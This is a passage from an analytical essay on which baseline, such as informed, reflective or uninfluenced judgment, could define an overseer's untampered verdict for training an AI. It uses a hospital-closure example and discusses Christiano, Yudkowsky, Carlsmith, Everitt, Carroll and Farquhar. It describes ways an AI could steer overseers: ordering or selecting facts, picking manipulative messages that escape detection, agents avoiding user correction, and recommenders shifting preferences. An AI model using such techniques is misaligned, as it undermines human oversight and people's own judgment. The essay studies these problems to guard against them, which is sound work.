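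Another answer is to vary the order, as the ice-cream testers do, and average the results. Clara's and Nadia's values average to 0, which leaves the plan undecided. If the numbers were less symmetrical, the average would favour one side, but it isn't obvious why a verdict that neither woman holds should be the standard for both. The testers' method works because a flavour fades and a rinse removes what is left. The only way to remove the effect of Clara's day with the surgical records is to make her forget them, which would leave her less than fully informed.

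The best repair is probably to define the baseline, $J(h, F)$, only when every reasonable presentation of the facts, whatever its order and form, leads to the same judgment. The baseline would still work in the cases that made it attractive, since the owner of the vault will say that the diamond is gone however she learns it, and an overseer who misread the ambulance times will correct herself. But it would be undefined for the closure once the ambulance times are right. Someone also has to decide which presentations are reasonable. A year of daily tables should presumably not count, but two days of careful study in either order should.

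### Who prepares the facts

An AI that knows about Clara and Nadia can get either verdict from the overseer. It can start with the surgical records to get the hospital closed, or with the families to keep it open. An auditor who checks whether the overseer received all the relevant facts will find that she did. So even a complete and accurate briefing can carry the influence that the baseline was meant to exclude. Whoever selects, orders and words the facts has that influence, and when the AI is very capable, this will often be the AI itself, because nobody else knows what $F$ contains.

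Shah and colleagues see part of the danger. They warn that a person who receives a persuasive explanation from an AI assistant may defer to it, and they list the tendency to give extra weight to what comes first or last among the biases that could affect human raters. They prefer debate, in which two copies of an AI try to expose flaws in each other's answers before a human judge. This is a good remedy for selective evidence, because if one AI leaves out five unfavourable findings, its opponent can easily win by pointing them out.

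Early experiments with debate have had mixed results. In many of them, the judge had to answer questions about a text that only the debaters could read in full. In two studies with human debaters, debate did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. In a later study, debate helped when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did. Because the answers were in the text, these experiments test whether debate can get facts across to a judge, not how the judge ought to weigh them.

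In a debate, one side still has to speak first, and both sides still choose their words to win. The designers could toss a coin to decide who goes first. That would be a real improvement, because the AI could no longer use the order to push the overseer toward the verdict it wants. But chance would then determine whether the overseer ends up judging as Clara does or as Nadia does.

Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, four of the researchers behind the DeepMind paper, faced a similar objection to a post about combining human and AI raters, in which they called humans "definitionally" accurate about human values. After a reader named Charlie objected, they explained that an AI's action can't be in line with human values if no human would endorse it even under the best conditions. Charlie asked how one could speak of accuracy at all when people's conclusions change with fairly arbitrary changes to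 what they read or how arguments are framed. The researchers replied by asking how anyone would know that an AI had learned human values properly without some human input to check it.

They are right that the standard has to depend on people at some point, and their condition excludes plans that nobody would accept. But it excludes neither closing the hospital nor keeping it open, since Clara endorses one and Nadia the other. The best conditions for judging between these plans would have to specify what a person reads, and someone would have to decide what they read first.

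## Is the standard what a person would judge after long reflection?

Clara and Nadia have the same facts and opposite verdicts, so giving them more information won't tell us whose verdict to use. But they could both think longer. Clara might notice that she gives families little weight mainly because she read the surgical records first. Nadia might ask whether she would still keep the hospital open if her own father needed an operation. The reflective-human baseline defines the untampered judgment as the one a person would make after long and careful deliberation of this kind. If both women deliberated long enough and reached the same verdict, it would no longer matter what either had read first.

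### What counts as reflection

The best-known account comes from John Rawls, who described in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) how someone might work out what she thinks about justice. She starts with her considered judgments, which are the ones she makes calmly and confidently, with nothing to gain from the answer. She then looks for general principles that would explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, she adjusts whichever she finds less convincing, and she continues until her principles and judgments agree. Rawls called this state reflective equilibrium.

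Two people can start with the same conflicting beliefs and resolve the conflict differently. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a man called Giovanni who thinks it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit. Giovanni also thinks it is fine to buy such a suit instead of paying to save a child far away, and he sees no morally important difference between the cases. These three beliefs conflict. Giovanni would decide that there is a difference, but someone else might stop buying suits, and both would then have consistent views. Rawls explicitly declined to ask whether different people's considered judgments would lead them to the same principles.

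Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) had a more practical aim, to choose a goal for an AI far more capable than people. It starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, when it is in box B. Fred's volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would have asked for it had he known where the diamond was. To serve people's volitions, an AI would need a procedure that takes a description of a person's mind and works out what that person would want. A procedure could be described this way and still fail to do it. Yudkowsky's joking example is a procedure that imagines a potted plant in Fred's place and reads his wishes from the waving leaves.

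Yudkowsky proposes that the AI should do what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. Knowing more helps with the boxes. Thinking faster helps someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks but would find a much simpler way if he spent another week on it. Being more the people we wish we were matters in cases like Fred's plan to murder Steve. Fred tells himself that he wants to protect others, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count it as part of Fred's volition.

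The further the AI extrapolates, the less anyone should trust the result. Yudkowsky therefore wants it to track how unpredictable a volition is (its spread), how much it contradicts itself (its muddle), and how hard it would be to explain to the person as he is now (its distance). The AI should need much better evidence to act because of a distant volition than to refrain from acting because of one. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our remote future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp. Yudkowsky thinks this is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but perhaps not to fill everyone's life with them. If the extrapolation gets too chaotic, the AI should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

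Yudkowsky would stop extrapolating much earlier when one person is judging what another wants. Once Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, nobody should claim to be following his volition, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of running other people's lives. Yudkowsky thinks an AI calls for different precautions. That may be right for an AI that extrapolates honestly, but an overseer could not check an AI's claims about her wiser self, just as the residents of the planned city could not check claims about theirs.

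### Choosing tomorrow's self

Christiano and colleagues outline a way to approach the judgment a person would reach after long reflection through small steps, each of which she could judge for herself. Even if eliciting latent knowledge works, so that an AI honestly answers unambiguous questions about the results of its actions, the overseer can't just ask it how good those results are, because that question is ambiguous. Judging the distant future may also take concepts that nobody has yet, for example to decide whether some alien form of life matters morally. The overseer therefore judges only the next 24 hours and leaves judgments about anything later to the person she will be a day from now.

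If we ignore chance, the procedure goes like this:

1. The AI considers many possible worlds, which differ in what it does. Most of them contain somebody the overseer could delegate to, such as herself tomorrow if the AI locks the door, and herself tomorrow if it doesn't.
2. She asks the AI what happened to each candidate and decides whom she would rather delegate to. If one of them missed a meal, she will probably choose the one who ate. She doesn't try to work out the long-run effects of her choice.
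3. Her favourite among all the candidates in all the worlds is $H_1$. Then $H_1$ chooses $H_2$ from the same worlds in the same way. Since $H_1$ exists only in a possible future, the AI has to predict what she would say.
4. $H_2$ chooses $H_3$, and so on for a long time, until the chain reaches a final delegate, $H_{\text{limit}}$.
5. The AI takes the action that it predicts $H_{\text{limit}}$ would like best.

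The overseer normally picks a version of herself as her delegate because she trusts people who are like her, but she can pick someone else if she is about to die or thinks that person would decide more wisely. She may have no idea what closing the hospital would do to the town over fifty years, but she can tell whether tomorrow's self has slept, heard both sides and talked to the people she wanted to consult. After many such steps, a delegate might understand the town's future well enough to judge it.

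Christiano and colleagues state four assumptions. First, keeping people safe and reasonably happy has to be fairly easy while the AI pursues complicated plans to gather resources and keep options open. Second, people have to accept an AI that looks after the basics by present moral standards and otherwise mostly waits for them to work out what is good. Third, the AI has to be able to do basic reasoning about what people want and what they will say later. Fourth, the people in the chain have to be basically reasonable. The last assumption is modest for a person choosing between two versions of tomorrow, but it has to hold for every delegate, including those nobody alive today could understand.

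Waiting is an important part of Christiano and colleagues' proposal. The AI only has to keep people safe and gather resources that they can use later, whatever they decide. Christiano and colleagues don't expect it to predict in detail what distant delegates will think. That is sensible for questions that can wait, but the decision about the hospital can't wait for $H_{\text{limit}}$. If the hospital stays open in the meantime, more people die, and if it closes and the delegates later object, the staff will have left.

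An AI might also find it easier to make future people easily pleased than to serve them well. To prevent this, Christiano and colleagues would ask a person in one possible future to judge the others, again by questioning the AI. Making the people in a world easy to please then wouldn't raise that world's score. They admit that this complicates matters, since the judge's preferences may differ from those of everyone in the world she is judging.

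### If reflection had an endpoint

If long reflection would lead the overseer to one definite verdict, we could again treat her as a sensor. The state being measured would be her verdict after ideal reflection, and the reading would be what she says today, which could be wrong. An AI could even correct for manipulation, as an engineer corrects for a scale that reads a kilo too heavy.

Paul Christiano worked out this correction in 2021 while answering comments on his story about how AI might go wrong. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about philosophy and AI, imagined an attacker who tells his own AI to talk to Christiano, perhaps for years, so that Christiano comes to believe in some ideology and spreads it to his friends. Dai asked how Christiano's AI could tell these conversations from normal ones. Christiano answered that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication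 as composing it. If the attacker drafts many messages and sends the one he expects to work best, an equally capable defender can also predict its effect.

In Christiano's simple case, $X$ is the judgment he would reach after ideal reflection, and $X'$ is the judgment he actually reaches. The AI acts on $X''$, its best estimate of $X$. An attacker sends a message $M$ that distorts $X'$, hoping to shift $X''$ as well. Christiano claims that the attacker can't predict which way $M$ will shift $X''$, provided the AI knows everything the attacker knows.

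To see why, let $K$ be everything the attacker knows. The AI's estimate is $X'' = \mathbb{E}[X \mid X', M, K]$, the average value of $X$ given all its evidence. Once the attacker has chosen his message, his own forecast of that estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}[X'' \mid M, K] = \mathbb{E}[X \mid M, K] = \mathbb{E}[X \mid K].$$

The first equality holds because nobody can predict which way new evidence will move a best estimate that already uses what they know. The second holds because the attacker composed $M$ from $K$, so $M$ contains no information about $X$ beyond what is in $K$, and because the ideal reflection that determines $X$ doesn't involve reading $M$. The right-hand side therefore doesn't depend on $M$, so no message serves the attacker better than any other.

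For example, let positive values of $X$ favour closing the hospital, and suppose that $X$ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The overseer's judgment $X'$ adds independent noise, also with a variance of 1. If $X$ and the noise both follow bell curves, the AI's best estimate is $X'' = X'/2$, because only half of the variation in her judgment comes from $X$. An attacker who secretly pushes her judgment up by 1 raises the estimate by 0.5. If the AI knows about the push, it subtracts 1 before halving, so the push doesn't change the estimate.

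If the AI has only partial knowledge of how attackers behave, it is only partly protected from them. Suppose it knows only that such attackers push by 1 on average, with a variance of 1. Her judgment is then less reliable evidence, and the best estimate becomes $(X' - 1)/3$. An attacker who pushes by 2 makes the estimate 1/3 higher than an average push would. He can predict this only because he knows the size of his push and the AI doesn't.

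Asking more people makes a hidden attack worse. If nine people judge with independent noise, the AI correctly gives their average a weight of 9/10, instead of the 1/2 it would give one person's judgment. An attack that secretly raises all nine judgments by 1 then raises the AI's estimate by 0.9, compared with 0.5 for one person.

An engineer can find out that a scale reads a kilo too heavy by putting a known weight on it, but nobody has a known $X$ to test an overseer with. Comparing her verdicts with one another, or with other people's, shows how much they vary but not whether they all share an error. The AI would have to get its figures from some theory of what ideal reflection is and how real judgments depart from it. In his list of complications, Christiano first admits that we have no definition of the ideal process. He also says there that he wouldn't want an AI to defer to him merely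 as evidence about $X$.

### Who decides how to reflect?

Carlsmith argues that no one can simply supply the missing definition. He had long leaned towards the view that what a person should value depends on what an idealized version of her would value. But a blow to the head or brainwashing can also turn a confused person into someone with settled values, so a defender of the view has to say which processes count as reflection. The defender can't define reflection as whatever leads to the right verdict, because on this view the verdict is right only because reflection leads to it.

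One could choose the procedure for reflection without consulting the person's own views. Perhaps she should weigh simple principles against her intuitions as a good physicist weighs simple theories against data. Physicists have a reason to prefer simple theories if the truth in physics is often simple. But if there is no independent moral truth, it is unclear why an overseer should favour a principle about hospitals for being simple, unless she happens to care about simplicity.

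Using the reflection procedure she currently endorses avoids imposing a stranger's ideal on her. But she may be torn about how to reflect, as she is about the hospital. Carlsmith imagines a man, Bob, whose preferred way of settling his inner conflicts depends on the weather, his breakfast and the order in which he has read certain books. People can also endorse bad procedures, such as one that fixes their opinions before they have learned much.

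We might instead use the procedure that the overseer would endorse after reflecting well. That is circular, since we still need to know what reflecting well is. It also isn't enough that people who have gone through a procedure approve of it, because anyone able to brainwash the overseer into devoting her life to paperclips could probably also make her grateful for the brainwashing.

Carlsmith gives the example of a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or obvious mistakes in logic. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. As in the stories about the conspiracy theories and the cult, she would object to the change beforehand and approve of it afterwards. We therefore can't say whether her ideal reflection includes reading the novel unless we side with either egoism or altruism.

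Very long reflection also produces judges whom nobody can understand. Carlsmith imagines a descendant of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who shows him an ideal world full of tiny mirrored machines with light bouncing between them. The machines are probably not conscious. The descendant can explain their appeal only by vaguely comparing it to happiness and abstract jazz, but warns that filling the world with happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether the descendant sees something precious that he misses or has gone wrong.

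A defender can hope that all reasonable ways of reflecting converge, and they might. Even if they don't, Carlsmith doesn't think that some vagueness ruins a standard. Hardly any plausible idealized version of him would want to spend its resources on eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake by his own lights, even if those versions disagree about much else. Yudkowsky's proposal uses a similar idea, in that he wants the AI to act where people's extrapolated wishes converge and to leave options open where they don't.

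This is the best way to use the baseline. If an AI has talked someone into joining a cult that almost every reflective version of her would reject, we can call that tampering without knowing exactly how she ought to reflect. But after reflection she could plausibly decide either way about closing the hospital, so an AI that has persuaded her to close it can truthfully say that some reflective versions of her would approve.

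Carlsmith concludes that a person can treat her hypothetical selves as advisers but eventually has to choose for herself, and that by choosing she partly creates her values instead of discovering them. If he is right, an AI that steers the overseer's choice need not lead her away from any correct answer. We could still object that the choice was hers to make, but comparing her verdict with an ideal one wouldn't show who made it.

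### Mistakes along the chain

Christiano and colleagues note that their chain of delegates could fail even if the procedure is good, because small mistakes in choosing each delegate could add up to a large one. The overseer can inspect $H_1$, but she has to rely on $H_1$ to choose $H_2$ well, and nobody compares the thousandth delegate with the original overseer.

How serious this is depends on whether people recover from wrong choices. Suppose each daily choice has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong and nobody ever recovers. The probability that the chain is still sound is then $0.999^{365}$, or about 69%, after a year and below 3% after ten years. Halving the daily risk would raise the ten-year figure only to about 16%. But if someone who has gone wrong has a 1 in 100 chance of recovering each day, the chain is sound about 91% of the time in the long run. So delegates' continued ability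 to notice and undo their mistakes may matter more than avoiding every mistake.

A good manipulator would leave a person unable to recognize the manipulation, even after long reflection. Christiano and colleagues describe a person who watches a ten-second advertisement designed by a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips in the world. Five years later, she decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes herself to making them. She finds nothing wrong when she looks back over her deliberation. If her later conclusions set the standard, the AI ought to help her make paperclips. Christiano and colleagues tentatively propose comparing her with the versions of herself who happened to see other advertisements.

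People's judgment can also go wrong when no one is manipulating them. Christiano and colleagues suppose that breathing a slightly different atmosphere would derange people too slowly for an observer to notice. They suggest keeping people, where possible, in the conditions to which they are adapted. That advice is hard to reconcile with a baseline that may require thousands of years of thought, since no human is adapted to thinking for that long.

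Christiano and colleagues mainly reply that ordinary life carries the same risk. People already make daily choices that affect who they will be tomorrow, and any hope that humanity will reach good conclusions depends on the same "bucket brigade", in which each person hands the job on to the next. An AI that follows the chain acts on these choices, but people can make them as cautiously as before. Christiano and colleagues say the process is about as likely to end well as it would be without AI, though they don't claim that it will. They add that there is little hope anyway if our future selves can't work out what to do with all the tools they may have built.

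This is a reasonable defence of the chain as a plan for the future. Rejecting it because errors might accumulate would also mean rejecting growing up. But as a standard for detecting tampering, the chain has to do better than ordinary life, where people have always manipulated each other. The procedure also lets the overseer choose her favourite from all the candidate tomorrows that a powerful AI is considering, whereas ordinary life gives her only one. With so many to choose from, the one she likes best may well have faults she can't see.

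### Reflecting among people one can't trust

If the overseer tried to protect her reflection by doing it alone, she would probably reflect badly. She can't learn what it is like to lose a local hospital without listening to people who might lose one, and other people often notice mistakes that she would miss. Yudkowsky says that an extrapolation shouldn't show who we would become by making our decisions "alone in a padded cell". Christiano told Dai that ideal deliberation is probably better understood as something people do together, and that this makes the line between deliberation and manipulation fuzzier.

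If the overseer consults other people as she reflects, whatever has influenced them can also affect her judgment. Clara might give her an honest account of the surgical records without realising that an AI chose which records Clara saw. Even people whom no AI has influenced may arrive, after reflection, at values that the overseer would hate. In a later essay, Carlsmith observes that the reasoning behind worries about AI tends to extend to humans, until it implies that we can't trust other people to reshape the universe according to the values they would hold after reflection either.

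Dai's attack takes advantage of this dependence. The attacker's AI imitates an ordinary conversation about what is right, but it chooses its contributions to lead Christiano to a particular conclusion. It makes no threats and doesn't misstate any fact that his AI could look up. Any false belief the conversation leaves him with is a philosophical one, and neither he nor his AI can recognise it as false. Dai thinks they could recognise it only if someone had solved metaphilosophy, the study of which kinds of philosophical reasoning reliably lead to the truth.

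Christiano answers that the attack would leave a statistical trace. Suppose the attacker's AI generates several messages that a person might naturally send, and picks the one that moves him furthest towards the desired conclusion. Each message is unremarkable, but over time Christiano's own AI would detect that they keep pushing him in the same direction.

Suppose that each natural remark shifts the overseer towards or away from closing the hospital by a random amount, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The remark that most favours closure out of three shifts her towards it by about 0.85 on average. Nine remarks chosen this way move her by about 7.6, whereas nine natural ones would typically move her by about 3 either way, so her AI would have good reason to be suspicious. But that suspicion depends on knowing that natural remarks average out to 0. If the case for closure is simply better,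 an honest conversation might also move her by 0.85 per remark and leave her AI with the same record.

Christiano concedes that although his AI may be able to tell which of two messages pushes harder, it can't see the drafts that the attacker threw away, so it may not know whether the push is surprising or just what good reasoning would produce. He thinks this can happen only when the right conclusion depends on something that other people know and he and his AI don't, or when he wants to defer to a process that involves them. But many moral questions do depend on what other people know. The residents, for example, know better than the overseer what the closure would mean to them.

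Dai had also suggested a defence that he found troubling. Each person's AI could keep a model of what that person would say if nobody had compromised them, and treat anything too unusual as a sign of attack. If Dai then changed his mind about morality for good reasons, but in a way the models didn't expect, his own AI might warn him that Christiano's AI would flag the change as suspicious if he mentioned it. Humanity's moral beliefs would then depend more on what these filters let through than on what people thought. If the filters were wrong, anyone who tried to correct them might look like an attacker. Christiano said he would rather judge a message by its effects than guess whether someone had compromised the speaker, but he agreed that in this case his proposal would look a lot like Dai's.

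Christiano's broader answer is to put off the hard moral questions until the most dangerous period of technological change is over. In the meantime, people would tell their AIs not to treat untrusted data as evidence about what is good. He worries that many would instead keep arguing on the internet without asking their AIs for protection. Those who did give their AIs this instruction would still have to decide which of their past conversations to trust, and some of the untrustworthy ones may already have influenced how they decide.

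## Is the standard what a person would judge had they never been influenced?

If the overseer can't tell which of her past conversations to trust, she could try to remove the influence of all of them. The uninfluenced-human baseline defines her untampered judgment as the one she would make if the AI, or any other manipulator, had never affected her brain. This definition doesn't depend on how much she knows or how long she has thought. The idea is attractive because we treat cameras the same way. If someone finds a device in the cable that loops the footage, they take it out, and the camera shows the room again.

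However, no one is free of all influence, so this standard cannot be applied literally. The overseer learned from other people the word "hospital" and the idea that a town can owe its residents one. Her mother was a nurse, and she grew up in a country where ambulances are free. Without any such influences, she would have no language and no opinion about the closure. Removing the looping device from a camera works because the room then determines the picture. If we remove one influence on a person, her other influences determine the verdict, so a usable version of the standard has to specify which influences to remove and what would have been there instead.

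### Histories that disqualify a value

Some philosophers of autonomy think that whether a value is a person's own depends on how she came to have it. In a well-known example from Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day because she values philosophy above almost everything else. Beth is just as talented but cares more about other things. Their dean wants more work out of Beth, so he secretly hires brainwashers, who remove her competing values and implant Ann's. Beth is now as devoted and content as Ann, but Mele denies that she is autonomous in the same way, because the brainwashers bypassed her capacity to control her own mental life. She could have used that capacity to assess the new values and reject them.

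On this view, an ordinary upbringing needn't count as interference. A small child has few such capacities to bypass, and a parent who explains why we visit sick people helps to build them. Electrodes in the overseer's brain do count as interference. An AI that argues with her is a less clear case, because an argument works through her capacities, and we would need to know when a clever argument bypasses them instead.

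John Christman's "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991) argues, roughly, that a desire is a person's own if she did not resist its development, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it. Christman adds that nothing may have impaired her self-reflection, and that she must be minimally rational and not deceiving herself. So the overseer can look back on her mother's influence, find nothing to resist, and count her views on nursing as her own. The added conditions improve on simply asking whether she objects, because they rule out a brainwashed person's contentment. But a year of daily conversations with an AI could change what she is inclined to resist without impairing her self-reflection.

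Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is about people who adjust their wishes to what they can get, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster calls such a wish an adaptive preference. Unlike a preference that someone cultivates deliberately or learns from experience, it forms without the person noticing. He suggests that a preference learned from experience should last if the old options return, whereas an adaptive one should reverse. Suppose the town's hospital closes, and two years later the residents say they prefer the larger one they now use. If the town reopened its hospital and they went back to preferring it, their preference for the larger one was probably adaptive. This test can help explain a past preference, but the town would have to reopen a hospital to run it. An AI could also pass the test by making its changes permanent.

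These accounts can help an auditor decide which of the overseer's values to distrust, but they don't show what the overseer would judge without those values. Developers need to know that to train an AI on her untampered judgment. Computer scientists have tried to work it out by comparing her with herself at another time or in another possible world.

### The person before the AI acted

The easiest version to state uses a date, and scores the AI by what the overseer wanted just before it acted. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this idea for agents that can alter the rule that scores them. Let $R(S_t; \theta)$ be the reward that the state $S_t$ earns by a standard $\theta$, and let $\theta_t$ be the standard in force at time $t$. An ordinary agent maximises the sum of $R(S_t; \theta_t)$, so it can gain by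 changing $\theta_t$. Under their alternative, an agent that chooses an action at time $k$ maximises

$$\sum_{t > k} R(S_t; \theta_k),$$

which scores the whole future by the standard in force now.

One example is a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two tiles set the score for each object, one for rocks and one for diamonds, at either +1 or −1. The agent flips a setting by standing on its tile. The designers want diamonds, but the initial settings wrongly reward rocks. A user on the grid corrects the settings if the agent passes by. An ordinary agent sets both scores to +1 and collects everything.

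An agent that sticks to its present standard has no reason to do that, but it can go wrong in another way. If it takes into account that a correction would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and gathers rocks, because a future spent gathering diamonds is bad by its present standard. If it plans as though its standard will never change, it neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles. The user then corrects it, and it gathers diamonds.

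The incentives of an AI that serves the overseer's present view of the hospital also depend on how it treats the chance that she will change her mind. If it plans around that chance, it has an incentive to withhold the correct ambulance times from her. If it ignores that chance, it has no such incentive, but it will follow whatever view she holds next, even one that a lobbyist or its own careless remark has given her.

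The good behaviour of the second kind of agent also depends on Everitt and colleagues' assumption that the standard is private, meaning that it doesn't directly affect the rest of the world. A computer program's settings may meet this condition, but a person's values don't, because she acts on them. Suppose the overseer has always wanted a new ambulance station but thinks it rude to press the council for one. An AI that scores the future by her old values could still gain by making her ruthless, because a ruthless overseer would get the station built.

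### The person as she would be without the AI

Fixing a date also discards whatever the overseer would have learned by herself. To avoid this, Everitt and colleagues consider the standard that would have developed if the AI had followed some safe policy instead, one that exerts as little influence on the standard as possible. If $\tilde{\theta}_t$ is the standard that would then have been in force at time $t$, the AI maximises

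$$\sum_t R(S_t; \tilde{\theta}_t).$$

On the grid, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. If the agent had followed that policy, the user would have corrected the settings, so an agent that knows how the user behaves can predict the correction and gather diamonds. The agent can't raise its score by changing $\tilde{\theta}_t$, because its real actions don't affect an imagined world. It can only try to learn more about what $\tilde{\theta}_t$ would have been, though Everitt and colleagues warn that this incentive could lead an agent to interrogate its user by force.

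Unlike Christiano's correction for manipulation, this doesn't require a theory of how real judgments depart from ideal ones. The AI can learn from experience how people normally revise their standards, provided that revisions happen the same way in the real and imagined worlds. But the AI may ignore a real correction that the overseer wouldn't have made in the imagined world. If the overseer visits the hospital only because the AI has proposed closing it, and learns how much the residents depend on it, the AI could disregard what she learned.

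Recommender systems influence what people want to see, as well as choosing what they see. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that companies predict this influence before they deploy a system and compare it with how users' preferences would have changed naturally. Ideally, "naturally" would mean the way a user's preferences would develop if she were omniscient and had full control over the process, so this standard again depends on an informed human. Since nobody has data on omniscient users, the paper uses a recommender that picks items at random to approximate having no recommender, and calls the resulting changes natural preference shifts.

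Let $u_t$ be a list of numbers that describes a user's preferences at time $t$, and let $x_t$ describe the item she picks, so that $x_t^\top u_t$ measures how much she likes it. If $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ are the preferences she would have had under a safe alternative, the distance between the two histories is

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right].$$

The penalty is large when users enjoy what they pick only because the system has changed them. Carroll and colleagues use both the preferences users started with and the natural shifts in those preferences as safe alternatives. They claim only that a system that stays close to these is unlikely to do much harm, not that either is correct, and they accept that this will penalise some harmless systems.

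Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users, because nobody can look up a real user's preferences to check an estimate. Each user's preferences point in some direction on a circle, and these directions cluster around 130 degrees at the start. At each of ten steps, the user picks an item from a selection, and her preferences then move towards ones that the content she expects to see would satisfy more easily, a little like those of Elster's fox. Users choose more predictably in two regions of the circle, which allows a recommender to get more engagement from them there. The researchers trained short-sighted recommenders, which maximise immediate engagement, and long-sighted ones, which maximise engagement over the whole run. They trained each kind with and without a penalty for moving users away from the safe alternatives, and scored the users' choices by three sets of preferences.

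| Recommender | Preferences it produced | Starting preferences | Preferences under random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-sighted recommender without a penalty looks best when judged by the preferences its users have at the end, but by the preferences they started with, what they picked was worth slightly less than nothing. The penalty largely fixes this, although it lowers engagement by about 30%, a drop Carroll and colleagues describe as slight. The results were similar when they trained the recommender on a neural network model of the users, learned from 7,500 recorded histories, instead of on the simulated users themselves.

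The experiment shows that developers can measure and reduce departures from a chosen baseline, at least in a simulation built so that a long-sighted system would manipulate its users. It doesn't show that the baseline is the right one, because the penalised systems did well on scores that they were trained to raise. To infer preferences from clicks, Carroll and colleagues also had to assume a rule that connects the two, and they admit that several different preferences could explain the same choices. This is a practical case of the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann proved in general. The random recommender isn't neutral either, since it made users' preferences drift towards the opposite region from the one the unpenalised systems favoured. A user who sees random items still adapts to what is available, which depends on what people decided to make.

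### Giving the AI nothing to gain

Both versions so far need a good estimate of who the overseer would otherwise have been. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) aims only to remove the AI's incentive to change her. It divides the state of the world into a robust part, for which designers can specify good rewards, and a delicate part, for which they can't and which deliberate action can easily harm. A person's political beliefs might be delicate, and so might her view of what a town owes its residents. Unlike Everitt and colleagues' earlier analysis, this one allows the delicate part to affect the rest of the world.

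Let $Z_a$ be the delicate state that results if the AI takes action $a$, and let $\bar{a}$ be some default action. Ordinary training maximises $U(a, Z_a)$, the total reward that the action brings about by any route. A path-specific objective maximises

$$U(a, Z_{\bar{a}}),$$

the reward the action would bring about if the delicate state developed as it would under the default. The AI still gets credit for what $a$ does to the robust part of the world, but it gets no credit for effects that run through the person's mind.

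In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him and takes the short path. If we treat his position as delicate and calculate rewards as though he stayed on the path, the agent gains nothing by pushing him, so it takes the long path. But if the agent sometimes acts at random and accidentally knocks him into the river, it then takes the short path, since he is no longer in the way. Farquhar and colleagues think we often want this behavior. It would be less desirable in an AI that accidentally persuaded the overseer to close the hospital and then went ahead because she approved.

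The default matters less in a path-specific objective, which uses it only to calculate the reward, than in Carroll and colleagues' method, which penalizes moving people away from it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set the default. Designers can simulate what would happen to the delicate state under a trusted policy, assume a simple rule for how it normally changes, or hold it fixed at its current value. They tried all three in a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article, where users become more interested in whatever they see. All three slowed the drift in users' preferences by similar amounts, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. The recommenders still built up users' loyalty as before, because the researchers hadn't classified loyalty as delicate.

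However, the drift didn't stop, and even completely random recommendations caused some. Removing the incentive to change a delicate state protects people only if the state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens easily when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people already withstand influence from many directions. But they also describe a user who happens to be most interested in articles that would radicalise him. A recommender with no incentive to change his views would still radicalise him by recommending what interests him.

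The objective also treats teaching and flattery alike. Suppose the AI earns 1 if the overseer approves a sound plan and 0 if she rejects it. By default she would reject it, because she has misread the ambulance times. The AI could win her approval either by correcting her or by flattering her. In ordinary training both earn 1. Under the path-specific objective both earn 0, because the reward depends on a change in her mind. This removes the AI's reason to flatter her, but also its reason to correct her. Designers could classify beliefs about ambulances as robust and only her values as delicate, which would help in this case. But they would then have to separate her beliefs from her values, and Farquhar and colleagues call deciding what is delicate a complicated ethical decision.

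### One self among a thousand

Christiano and colleagues compare the overseer with many other possible versions of herself instead of one default version. An overseer whom an advertisement persuaded to value paperclips had no reason beforehand to care which advertisement she saw, and almost all the others would have left her thinking that a world full of paperclips would be bad. The researchers therefore propose judging the outcome by averaging over the possible worlds that look equally good to her in advance.

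The method relies on manipulation being rare unless someone selects for it. Suppose there are 1,000 advertisements she might have seen, and 999 of them leave her rejecting paperclips. If each of those selves gives the paperclip plan a value of −1 and the odd one gives it +100, the average is

$$\frac{999 \times (-1) + 100}{1000} \approx -0.9,$$

so the odd self loses and the AI should not make the paperclips. We don't need to know how the advertisement works, or even that there was any manipulation.

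But if the advertisement turns her into a fanatic who values the plan at +10,000, she outweighs the other 999 and the average rises to about +9. Giving each possible self one vote would prevent this, but it would also ignore how strongly each one feels. That seems wrong when a few of them have good reason to feel strongly, such as having learned that the plan would be a catastrophe.

The proposal also has to cover attackers other than the AI. Christiano and colleagues would do this by including the worlds in which an attacker had acted differently. They hope that an AI as sophisticated as the attacker would find that most messages the attacker could have sent don't lead to paperclips. If the AI knows only in the abstract that an attacker is at work, they hope it can use the same abstract reasoning to infer roughly what would have happened otherwise. They call this plausible but far from certain.

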